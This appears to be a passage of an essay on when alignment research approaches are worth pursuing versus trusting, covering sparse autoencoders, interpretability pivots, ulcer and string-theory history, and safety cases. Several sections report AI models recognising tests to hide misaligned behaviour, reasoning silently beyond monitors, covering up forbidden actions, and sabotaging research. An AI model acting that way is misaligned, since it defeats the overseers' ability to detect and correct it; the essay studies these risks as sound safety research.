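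The possible gain was large, there was plenty to do next, and the features had far more structure than chance would produce. These were reasonable grounds for pursuing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but not for believing that SAEs had found a model's true concepts. Google DeepMind regrets how it measured its progress afterwards. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accuracy and the number of features, and thinks it would have learned much faster by trying to apply SAEs to a task.

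### The test with harmful requests

Smith and colleagues set out to do that. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious tasks, such as detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned, SAEs should already make something new possible. So they looked for a task that people cared about for reasons unrelated to SAEs, that could be scored objectively, and where SAEs might have an advantage.

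Smith and colleagues would have counted it as a good sign if SAEs had merely come close to the best existing method while working differently. They did not require SAEs to win, which would rule out most new tools, since a new tool usually loses to an established one at first. If SAEs did badly, the team would still have a test for measuring later versions.

They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The model was the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts, checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind, and then tried them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, including two jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

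Some harmless prompts also looked harmful, so a detector that reacted only to alarming words would have failed. In training, a prompt might quote a dangerous request and ask only how many words it contained. In the final test, a prompt might ask the model to repeat such a request in capital letters.

The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. The SAE detectors worked in a similar way but could use only one or a few features. The team expected this limit to help with new jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

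The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New prompts and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training data | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

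The SAE detectors therefore fell behind where the team had expected them to do best. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, which lowered the probes' scores by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones (0.039 after the SAEs' extra training). The SAEs evidently lost some of the information needed to recognise a harmful request.

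SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to represent question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. This was slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probes also benefited from the cleaner data, but other researchers had found such patterns with simpler methods.

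### From a lost test to a change of priorities

Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. Other teams had meanwhile found SAEs disappointing for other kinds of detection, for making a model forget things and for steering its behaviour. The few clear successes mostly came from narrow or artificial tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar experience. The team wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, but each promising result disappeared once they compared it with a strong enough alternative.

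The DeepMind team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders, at least for a while, and speculated that the interpretability community had over-invested in them. It still recommended them for investigating unexplained failures, and would have welcomed work on their known faults, because it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from a fixable one.

The charge of over-investment makes sense as a judgement about expected gain. Suppose SAEs would be worth 100 if they transformed interpretability and 10 if they became one useful tool among many. At first, researchers might give the first outcome a chance of 0.2 and the second a chance of 0.5, for an expected gain of 25. After a run of disappointing results, those chances might be 0.02 and 0.6, for an expected gain of 8. A large programme that used resources worth 15 would have been a good investment before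 those results and a poor one afterwards. A small programme that used resources worth 2 and aimed only at the useful tool would still be worth running, with a net expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4.

So a technique can remain more likely than not to be useful and still deserve fewer researchers.

### Did the test bear on the question?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had described three early hopes for SAEs: that they would reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He regarded the first as still promising and thought DeepMind's experiment bore on the other two. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought it tested a different hypothesis, that a detector generalises better if it depends on a small number of sensible concepts. In his view, that hypothesis could be false even if an SAE were perfect,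 with nothing missing and every feature understandable, so a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that coped better with new jailbreaks.

This is a strong objection to treating the result as a test of whether SAEs find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues partly conceded it, writing that they were now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should have won. The experiment could not show whether the SAE missed the model's concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single such concept, in which case the SAE was working properly.

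Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He had also considered the other failed applications, the technical faults that kept emerging and the scarcity of convincing successes. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find a use for them. Members of his team disagreed about how much weight the jailbreak experiment deserved.

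Both men could be right. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that SAEs are good at separating concepts. If good SAEs would win a comparison like this one 30 per cent of the time and poor ones 10 per cent, one loss lowers that chance only to 44 per cent. Four independent losses lower it to 27 per cent. But the losses are not independent if researchers keep choosing tasks at which interpretability has no special advantage, and Marks thought they had often done so.

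He also argued that people were drawing too narrow a conclusion. Marks did not count a linear probe that only sorts prompts as interpretability, because it reveals nothing about how the model works. If such a simple method wins, that should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not just of SAEs. It might also be a reason to move researchers out of the field, rather than within it as a win for another interpretability method would be.

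But Marks shared DeepMind's main assumption that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He wanted a better choice of task. His example was a system that guesses people's professions from their biographies, which may rely on their gender. Marks and others had used SAEs to remove that influence without any labelled data isolating gender, which hardly any other technique could do. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder cases, but he still thought there were problems that only interpretability could solve. Another participant doubted that such problems would arise much in practice, since people willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect the missing data instead.

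### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By December 2025, Nanda's team had changed its goal as well as its opinion of SAEs. It had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and now wanted to solve more immediate safety problems, using whatever methods worked. Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the team announced it.

The team now begins a project by choosing a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence. Because the goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, the team then picks a proxy task that it can measure on a current model. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first. They may also explore out of curiosity, but they aim to stop after about two weeks and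 look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Interpretability researchers identified a pattern of activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model was running. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. The most effective pattern came from comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, despite all the work that had gone into them.

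Google DeepMind gave several reasons for the change. Earlier models had shown little behaviour worth investigating, but newer ones cheated on tasks and recognised when they were being tested. Researchers had also learned how to plant faults in a model. Progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing, and SAEs still made substantial errors when reconstructing activations, with no sign that those errors would go away. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that very powerful AI was two to five years away.

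The team argued that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more by working on a practical problem than on complete reverse-engineering. It called complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and could not rule out that it would succeed with more time. This is the right kind of claim for deciding how to divide researchers among approaches, because it concerns what one more person would add.

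The team acknowledged a weakness in proxy tasks. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on an easy test but miss more careful deception. If every team in the field judged its work by similar proxies, they could all improve their scores and still miss the same problem.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had a more basic worry, and thought that asking how research will have an impact within ten years draws people away from important discoveries. Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements could make AI much safer should generally favour them. The disagreement is partly about whether many partial solutions could solve alignment or whether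 it requires a new theory of intelligence. DeepMind's criterion is a good one if partial solutions are enough, but it would rule out the early work on a new theory if one is needed.

A third commenter, who had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and complained that the approach had dominated for years. Even if SAEs were likely to disappoint, they could have been worth trying, because researchers learned a good deal from the attempt. It is harder to defend having so many people work on them for so long before anyone tried them on ordinary tasks.

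The pragmatic approach was still small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on it.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic kept working on SAEs for longer. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes work on a new version and describes SAEs as a valuable tool. By then the company also had another way of reading activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The design resembles an SAE with a passage of text in the middle instead of a list of features.

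Training rewarded the two copies only for rebuilding the activation accurately, so nothing directly required the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and the team checked these findings by other methods. AI agents with access to the descriptions also beat the alternatives at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The method made it easier to do a task that people already wanted to do, which is the kind of result DeepMind had looked for from SAEs, but nobody had shown that the descriptions were generally accurate.

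On 3 December 2026 Anthropic announced a change of priorities much like DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had mainly been trying to completely understand the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gave more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete understanding had proved difficult, while translating activations into text worked well enough that Anthropic relied on it for some of its monitoring, though not as a primary line of defence.

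Lindsey's other reasons had less to do with how well either approach was working. People usually monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, and this may be getting less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Such developments make a tool that can read a model's activations more valuable, though not necessarily more likely to work.

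Two leading laboratories had now given up complete understanding as their main aim, about a year apart. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be, because DeepMind's main example was work by Lindsey's team, and researchers at the two companies had been debating SAEs in public since at least early 2025.

### Was the theory behind SAEs wrong?

Neither company based its decision on a finding that superposition was false. The most direct challenge to superposition came in autumn 2026, long after DeepMind had moved its researchers to other work.

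Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make the original case for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and he knows of no other published example that fits the theory. He attributes much of the apparent disorder in that model to its design. Adding improvements that other engineers had introduced to help networks learn, without changing the model's size or training data, made between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

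Results in language models were similar. In a preliminary study of a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the cases examined had one main job and another 7 per cent had two related ones. He notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job, and he presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

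Others found some support for it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do, but it also comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes from outside the company, from research done in a programme run by Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so being able to read single neurons does not make the whole network simple.

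This work has attracted commercial interest even though other researchers have not agreed about it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

If Cammarata is right, SAEs were meant to solve a problem that networks mostly do not have. DeepMind's decision to work less on them would look even better. But its pessimism about complete reverse-engineering, which it held for similar reasons, would look worse, because people could study the network directly.

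It would not make SAEs worthless either, because finding the question-mark pattern in the training prompts did not depend on superposition.

### Which reasons were about correctness?

The reasons the two companies gave fall into different groups.

| Reason for the change | What it is about |
|---|---|
| SAE features do not match a true set of concepts, and there may be no such set | Correctness |
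| SAEs did worse than linear probes on new jailbreaks | Correctness of one prediction, which the team also took as a sign of promise |
| Errors in rebuilding activations showed no sign of going away | Promise, because progress had slowed |
| Successful uses were few and mostly artificial | Promise |
| New models show more behaviour worth studying | Promise, because there are better experiments to run |
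| SAEs were not useful enough for the effort going into them | Promise, compared with cost |
| Translating activations into text was going well | Promise |
| Written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what a model will do | The value of success |

Only the first of these is plainly a judgment about correctness, and DeepMind did not treat it as decisive. Its team wrote that a decent approximation might be enough for many purposes, then tested whether SAEs provided one. If SAEs had passed, the team would probably have kept working on them while still doubting that the features SAEs found were the true ones.

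The second reason belongs to both groups. The team wrongly predicted that SAE detectors would cope better with new jailbreaks. That error is evidence about correctness in the ordinary scientific sense. But the prediction concerned a use of SAEs, and the team cared about it mainly because it wanted to know whether SAEs were worth more work.

Laboratories understandably make such decisions mostly on promise, because they have to assign their researchers to something every month, while the question of whether networks have true concepts may stay open for years. It also seems fair that they applied much the same standard when they assigned researchers to SAEs as when they later moved some of them to other work. In neither case did they have proof of whether SAEs worked.

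### Backing an uncertain hypothesis

Anthropic had been unusually open about acting without proof in another case. Its *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters, proposes a strategy for early AI systems that match human experts in at least some important areas. Developers would train a model as well as they could, then check it for misalignment in many largely independent ways, including interpretability audits and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep checking after release.

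The hypothesis is that this process will probably reach a model with no remaining warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic wrote that it was not certain of the hypothesis, but that the idea had already motivated major parts of its safety research. It was also hiring for several teams, two of them new, to take the work further.

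Anthropic thought a proper theory of alignment would be better than building and testing more checks, but was unlikely to arrive in time. It argued that more checks would get a developer to the level of confidence it wanted before releasing a model sooner than a deeper science would, whatever that level was. The essay treated how confident a developer ought to be before release as a separate question, so it recommended a large research effort without claiming that the results would justify relying on a model.

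Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing could not have caught, but this was weak evidence, because developers are least likely to know about the misalignment that testing cannot catch. A trial in which researchers looked for a hidden goal that others had planted in a model was more informative, because those who planted it knew the answer. Several independent methods helped to reveal the goal, though under what Anthropic called relatively favourable conditions.

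The strategy also becomes riskier with use, because each time developers retrain a model until it passes the same checks, they may be selecting for models that evade them. How much this matters depends on the number of checks and on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose that each check independently misses half of all misaligned models, and that an aligned model always passes. The table gives the chance that the first model to pass every check is aligned.

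| | Half of attempts produce an aligned model | One attempt in a hundred does |
|---|---|---|
| Two checks | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Six checks | 0.98 | 0.39 |

With six checks, a developer needs about 2 attempts on average to get a first pass if training usually goes well, and about 39 if it rarely does. A developer who needed dozens of attempts should therefore trust the eventual success much less. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but six checks that share a blind spot may offer no more protection than one. Anthropic recommended that researchers with full knowledge of the checks try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeed, the checks need work, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety because a model can be misaligned in so many ways.

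The essay also names conditions under which the strategy would stop working, which makes it easier to decide when to abandon it. Models that reason much better than people may be too hard to align by trial and error, and they may get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. Anthropic hoped that earlier, trustworthy models would by then be doing much of the safety research.

One of the essay's assumptions already looks less secure. It argued that a misaligned model would struggle to evade every check, partly because, if trends in model design continued, the model could not do much more unwritten reasoning than models could in 2025. Lindsey's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that this ability is growing. This makes the existing checks less likely to be good enough, and it also gives Anthropic what Fleisher would call an inquisitive reason to work on better ones. Anthropic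 could reasonably trust its checks less and assign more people to them.

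## What goes wrong when the two grounds are confused?

People who treat acceptance and pursuit as one judgement may wrongly drop an idea because nobody has shown that it is true, or trust one because many people are working on it. Philosophers' favourite example of an idea dropped too soon is the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. The usual version of the story is partly wrong, but the true history is just as useful.

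### The theory that doctors stopped testing

In the usual version, doctors in the early twentieth century disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and reported no bacteria. Hardly anyone looked again until Marshall and Warren around 1980. Zollman, whose simulated scientists sometimes abandoned the better method too soon, used this as a real example and wrote that everything had been "done by the book". On this account, medicine lost about thirty years even though each doctor made a reasonable decision.

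Palmer had stained the tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, which shows tissue structure well but is unsuitable for finding spiral bacteria. Marshall and Warren used a silver stain, which shows them. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, argue that Palmer's study was therefore much weaker evidence against the bacterial theory than people later supposed. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron had stressed the importance of silver staining, and Palmer even cited their paper.

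Suppose a doctor in 1953 gave the bacterial theory a 0.2 chance of being true. If Palmer's method would have missed the bacteria only 5 per cent of the time, finding none should have lowered that chance to about 0.01. If it would have missed them 90 per cent of the time, the chance should have fallen only to 0.18. Either figure is a good reason not to accept the theory. But at 0.18, staining more tissue with silver would have been an excellent use of a few months, and even at 0.01 it might have been worth trying, because ulcers were common and the test was cheap.

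Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. Following Lakatos, they ask whether its supporters had reasonable answers to the evidence against it and definite work to do next. They answer yes to both, without claiming that doctors should have believed the theory.

Palmer probably doesn't deserve the blame, though, because most doctors had already abandoned the bacterial theory before his study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers published from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Acid came up in 145 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The search left out work in other languages and may have missed some relevant papers, but these gaps are unlikely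 to explain such a large difference.

Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for its decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes. Edward Rosenow, for example, thought streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, but others could not reproduce his results. Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers, and introduced an operation that cut the nerve responsible for acid secretion. The operation remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War, and some tried to define an "ulcer type" of person.

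These were good reasons to doubt that bacteria were the cause, but weaker reasons to stop looking. Rosenow's failure was evidence against streptococci, not against a microbe nobody had yet identified. Treatments that reduced acid worked, which showed that acid mattered but not why some people had too much of it. According to the Nobel Assembly (2005), the current view is that bacteria inflame the lower part of the stomach, which makes the upper part produce more acid. So acid and bacteria were partly two stages of the same process. Doctors who asked only which theory to accept could easily miss this, because the evidence for acid looked like evidence against bacteria.

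It is less clear that doctors actually reasoned from "not accepted" to "not worth pursuing". Some may have found other work more attractive, and Radomski and colleagues leave open whether the result was just an unfortunate division of labour. They also note that few theories have suffered this fate. The other prominent examples are Gregor Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift. The short list is only partly reassuring, because historians can't count correct theories that a field dropped and nobody revived.

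The revival began by chance. In 1979 Warren, a pathologist, noticed a thin blue line on a stomach sample, thought it might be bacteria, and ordered a silver stain, according to a teaching case from NSTA, the American science teachers' association. By then doctors had flexible endoscopes, which gave pathologists much better samples from living patients. Warren and Marshall later studied 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost all of those with ulcers.

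When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in 1984 that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* caused stomach inflammation, other researchers were very sceptical but came round within a few years, according to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*. Their scepticism did little harm, because people were testing the proposal. Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan (2013), in *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*, report that Marshall and another researcher, Morris, drank the bacteria and developed stomach inflammation. In later trials, treatment cured patients only when it eliminated the bacteria.

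Alignment researchers who drop an approach can avoid part of this mistake by recording exactly what failed. Suppose a team trains a model to criticise another model's work, and the critic misses most of the errors planted in that work. The result counts against that way of training critics, but it counts against using AI to check AI in general only if a good version of that idea would probably have passed the same test.

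### The only game in town

String theory raises the opposite worry, since for decades it has had many researchers and no direct experimental support. It describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny strings that appear to us as different particles when they vibrate differently. Physicists value it because it might describe gravity and the three other known forces in a single theory. But Cabrera explains in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that a direct test would require energies several orders of magnitude beyond what present accelerators can reach. The theory also has about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, and nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe. Even so, string theorists wrote most of their field's top-cited papers for many years, and many strongly trusted the theory.

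The physicist Lee Smolin attributed much of this to groupthink and career incentives. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, thinks string theorists had better reasons. Ruiz de Olano's *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?* summarises the three arguments Dawid finds in their work. First, physicists have searched hard for another theory that would do the same job, without success. Second, string theory has solved problems it was not designed to solve. Physicists first proposed it as a theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and only later found that it implied a particle that carries gravity. Third, other theories from the same research tradition, developed in similar ways, have usually succeeded.

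Dawid uses the example of the Higgs hypothesis, which physicists trusted for decades before they could test it. Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology* quotes his explanation that no other theory in sight could satisfactorily account for the masses of particles. Experiments eventually proved the physicists right, but it would be strange to say their earlier confidence had no basis.

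We can make the argument from a lack of alternatives precise. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that only one theory could do the job, and a 0.8 chance that ten could, each equally likely to be right. Before physicists look for alternatives, the theory they already have has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 chance of being right. The table shows how much their confidence should rise if they look and find none.

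| Chance that the search would miss all nine rivals if they existed | Chance that the theory is right after the search |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |

An unsuccessful search for alternatives can be evidence for a theory, but only if the search was a good one. If nearly everyone works on string theory, few people are left to look for alternatives, and their failure to find any shows very little. Concentrating on a theory therefore weakens one of the best arguments for believing it. Dawid himself argues in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020) that taking such arguments seriously is a reason to pursue alternative programmes, not to suppress them.

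Even critics who accept the logic doubt how much support it provides. In a seminar talk, Menon objected that Dawid has not shown, as he needs to, that this kind of support is more than negligible. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), argues that string theory does have alternatives. One is loop quantum gravity, which Rovelli helped to develop. Dawid does not count it as a true alternative because it does not try to unify all the forces. Whether string theory is the only candidate therefore depends on what physicists want a theory to do. Alignment researchers disagree even more about what an approach should do, so "nothing else would work" is a weak argument for an approach unless its supporters say what it is supposed to achieve.

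Cabrera thinks both sides of the dispute over string theory have confused pursuing a theory with believing it. A string theorist who expresses trust in the theory may mean that it is true or that it is well worth more work. Peter Woit, a critic, was surprised that leading theorists chose to believe a theory that predicted nothing instead of giving up on it. The lack of predictions is a good reason not to believe string theory, but showing that people should stop working on it takes a further argument.

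Cabrera proposes keeping Dawid's three arguments and using them as reasons for pursuit. If a theory is the only available way to explain something important, it makes sense to keep working on it, even if it has serious problems. Its resemblance to earlier successes can suggest what to try next, as an analogy does. And its ability to connect unrelated facts makes it more valuable if true, even if not more probable. Newton's theory of gravity can't be more probable than the laws of Kepler and Galileo that follow from it, but it explains far more.

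Physicists have argued this way before. In 1960 J. J. Sakurai proposed a theory of the strong nuclear force from which he could not derive exact predictions. Ruiz de Olano shows that Sakurai tried to persuade others it deserved more work by pointing to unexpected connections it made, while admitting that its theoretical problems were too serious for it to be right as it stood.

Dawid told a conference in Munich that the arguments are reasons to believe string theory, not only to pursue it. That seems right in principle, since the table shows how a good search for rivals can raise a theory's probability. But the same facts usually support pursuit much more strongly. A rise from 0.28 to 0.30 would hardly change anyone's beliefs, while the absence of a rival could be a decisive reason to keep several research groups going. Many string theorists now seem to agree. In *String theory can survive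 even without empirical evidence*, Dawid reports that they often defend their work as worth pursuing rather than as likely to be correct, although he thinks the arguments for the theory look no weaker than they did 25 years ago.

None of the three arguments appeals to the number of people who work on string theory. Its popularity may reflect good reasons for pursuit, good jobs or interesting mathematics, and only some of these have anything to do with whether it is true. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* warns that string theorists may still be tempted to use Dawid's arguments to justify the theory's dominance, because they sound objective. (The paper is *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021).)

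Showing that an approach deserves work doesn't justify its dominance of a field. Smolin agrees that string theory is worth studying and mainly objects to how much of the field's attention it gets.

### When does agreement between researchers count as evidence?

A more careful argument is based on how people came to work on the same problem. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He called this "convergent evolution" because they had come to it from very different directions. He had come to it through biology and economics, where he had already met what he considered the same difficulties.

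If the three reached this view independently, their agreement is some evidence for it. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the origin of human concepts is a central problem in alignment, and that a researcher who thinks hard about the field will settle on it 60 per cent of the time if it is central and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. If one such researcher settles on it, the chance rises to 0.43. If three do so independently, it rises to 0.87. But if two of them took the idea from the third, the chance stays at 0.43, because there is still only one independent judgement.

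Wentworth's case falls between these. He told AXRP that he had read an influential series of essays associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about ten years earlier, had followed its work for years and had attended its summer programme in 2019. Garrabrant worked at MIRI. Wentworth replied that plenty of people, including some of MIRI's own staff, had followed it just as closely without reaching similar views. This is a fair answer to the charge that he merely absorbed its opinions, but it also means that many well-informed people did not converge, and they should be included in the calculation. If fifty people had thought hard about the field, about ten would have settled on this problem even if it were not central, so finding three who agree would prove little.

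He suspected that most of the others had not thought the problem through far enough, and said that people tend to converge the longer they stay in the field. He may be right, but people who disagree with a field's main assumptions are also more likely to leave it, so those who remain would agree more over time even if nobody learned anything. To find out whether learning or departures explain the convergence, one would have to ask the people who left.

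The three had converged on a question, and people who think a question is important may still answer it very differently. This convergence is a reason for others to work on the question, but hardly any reason to accept a particular theory of abstraction.

Agreement is strong evidence when people would probably not have agreed if they were wrong. The agreement that *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers is an example. According to the Nobel Assembly, the case rests on experiments with human volunteers, trials of antibiotics and studies of who gets ulcers. A volunteer may fall ill for some other reason, antibiotics may help in some other way, and infected people may differ from others in diet, but no single one of these explanations would account for all three results.

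Agreement among alignment researchers is weaker evidence when they share a funder, a mentor or a tool. If a funder pays mainly for work on one approach, the number of applicants who favour it reflects what the funder wants. Students of the same supervisor may have learned the same mistakes. Shared tools are harder to notice. Two teams might each find a "deception" feature in a model and take this as confirmation, even though they used the same software, the same training texts and the same way of naming features. A third team that found the same thing by a different method, in a different model, would add more evidence than another ten teams using the original software.

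The comparison with evolution also supports a more modest conclusion than it may seem to, because convergence can be real and useful and still break down when conditions change. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which is about how AI systems and other minds form concepts, points out that sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike despite very different ancestors. Their shared shape suits life in water, but it isn't evidence of what would work on land. Similarly, if independent teams all find that one method works best on today's models, their agreement is much weaker evidence about later models.

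A field can make its researchers' agreement more informative by asking them to write down which approach they favour, and why, before they hear one another's views. Agreement is also more informative when it goes against people's interests, as when researchers whose funding depends on one method conclude that another is better.

### Why is a promising method not safe to rely on?

Rosenow's theory of ulcers was reasonable to test, and injecting bacteria into laboratory animals was a way to pursue it. But Rosenow also advised surgeons to remove the supposed sources of infection, such as patients' teeth and tonsils, which meant relying on the theory to treat people. As Radomski and colleagues describe, it became clear that removing every possible source was impossible and life-threatening, and that people with such infections could be perfectly healthy.

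A company also relies on an alignment method when it uses the method to justify releasing an AI model, so it needs evidence that the method works on that model for that use. Neither the approach's popularity nor its promise can provide that evidence.

The required confidence depends on what an error would cost. Suppose that, compared with waiting, releasing a safe model gains 1 and releasing a dangerous one loses L. If p is the chance that the model is safe, release is better than waiting only when

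p × 1 > (1 − p) × L

If L is 99, p has to be above 0.99, so the company would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the method works. A method with a much lower chance of working, such as one in ten, may still be well worth researching.

A company can show how confident it should be with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the conclusion into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. Engineers have long used safety cases for things like nuclear plants and railways. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said it had introduced them for its models. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. Separate reviews make sense because staff who use a model in their work already rely on it to some extent.

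A safety case makes it harder to move from "this method is promising" to "this model is safe" without noticing, because somebody has to write down the steps between them. But writing one doesn't make a system safer, and a company can fill a well-organised document with poorly supported claims.

The UK AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 with *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. In debate, AI systems argue about an answer, a judge who may know much less than they do decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, which would make honesty the best way to win. The sketch describes an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Developers would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it worked.

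The argument that this agent is safe depends on four claims. The table gives one way each could be false.

| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | It avoided some strategies during training, so training never corrected them |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | A dishonest debater can win with an argument too tangled for anyone to find the flaw |
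| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Its work changes, and further training does not catch the change in time |
| Its work can tolerate some errors | A few well-placed false results do lasting damage |

The institute set out research problems that people would have to solve before this argument could be convincing. A successful experiment on debate might support only one of the four claims. If each claim has a 0.95 chance of being true, given that the others are, the chance that all four are true is only about 0.81. For that chance to reach 0.99, each claim would need a chance of about 0.9975.

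The claim about tolerating errors shows that a company could close the gap without better evidence about debate. It could give the agent less access to important systems, or have people repeat the agent's most important experiments. If such limits reduced L from 99 to 4, the company would need only a 0.8 chance that the agent is safe, and 0.81 would be just enough. It would need good evidence that the limits work, but that may be easier to get than evidence about an AI system's honesty.

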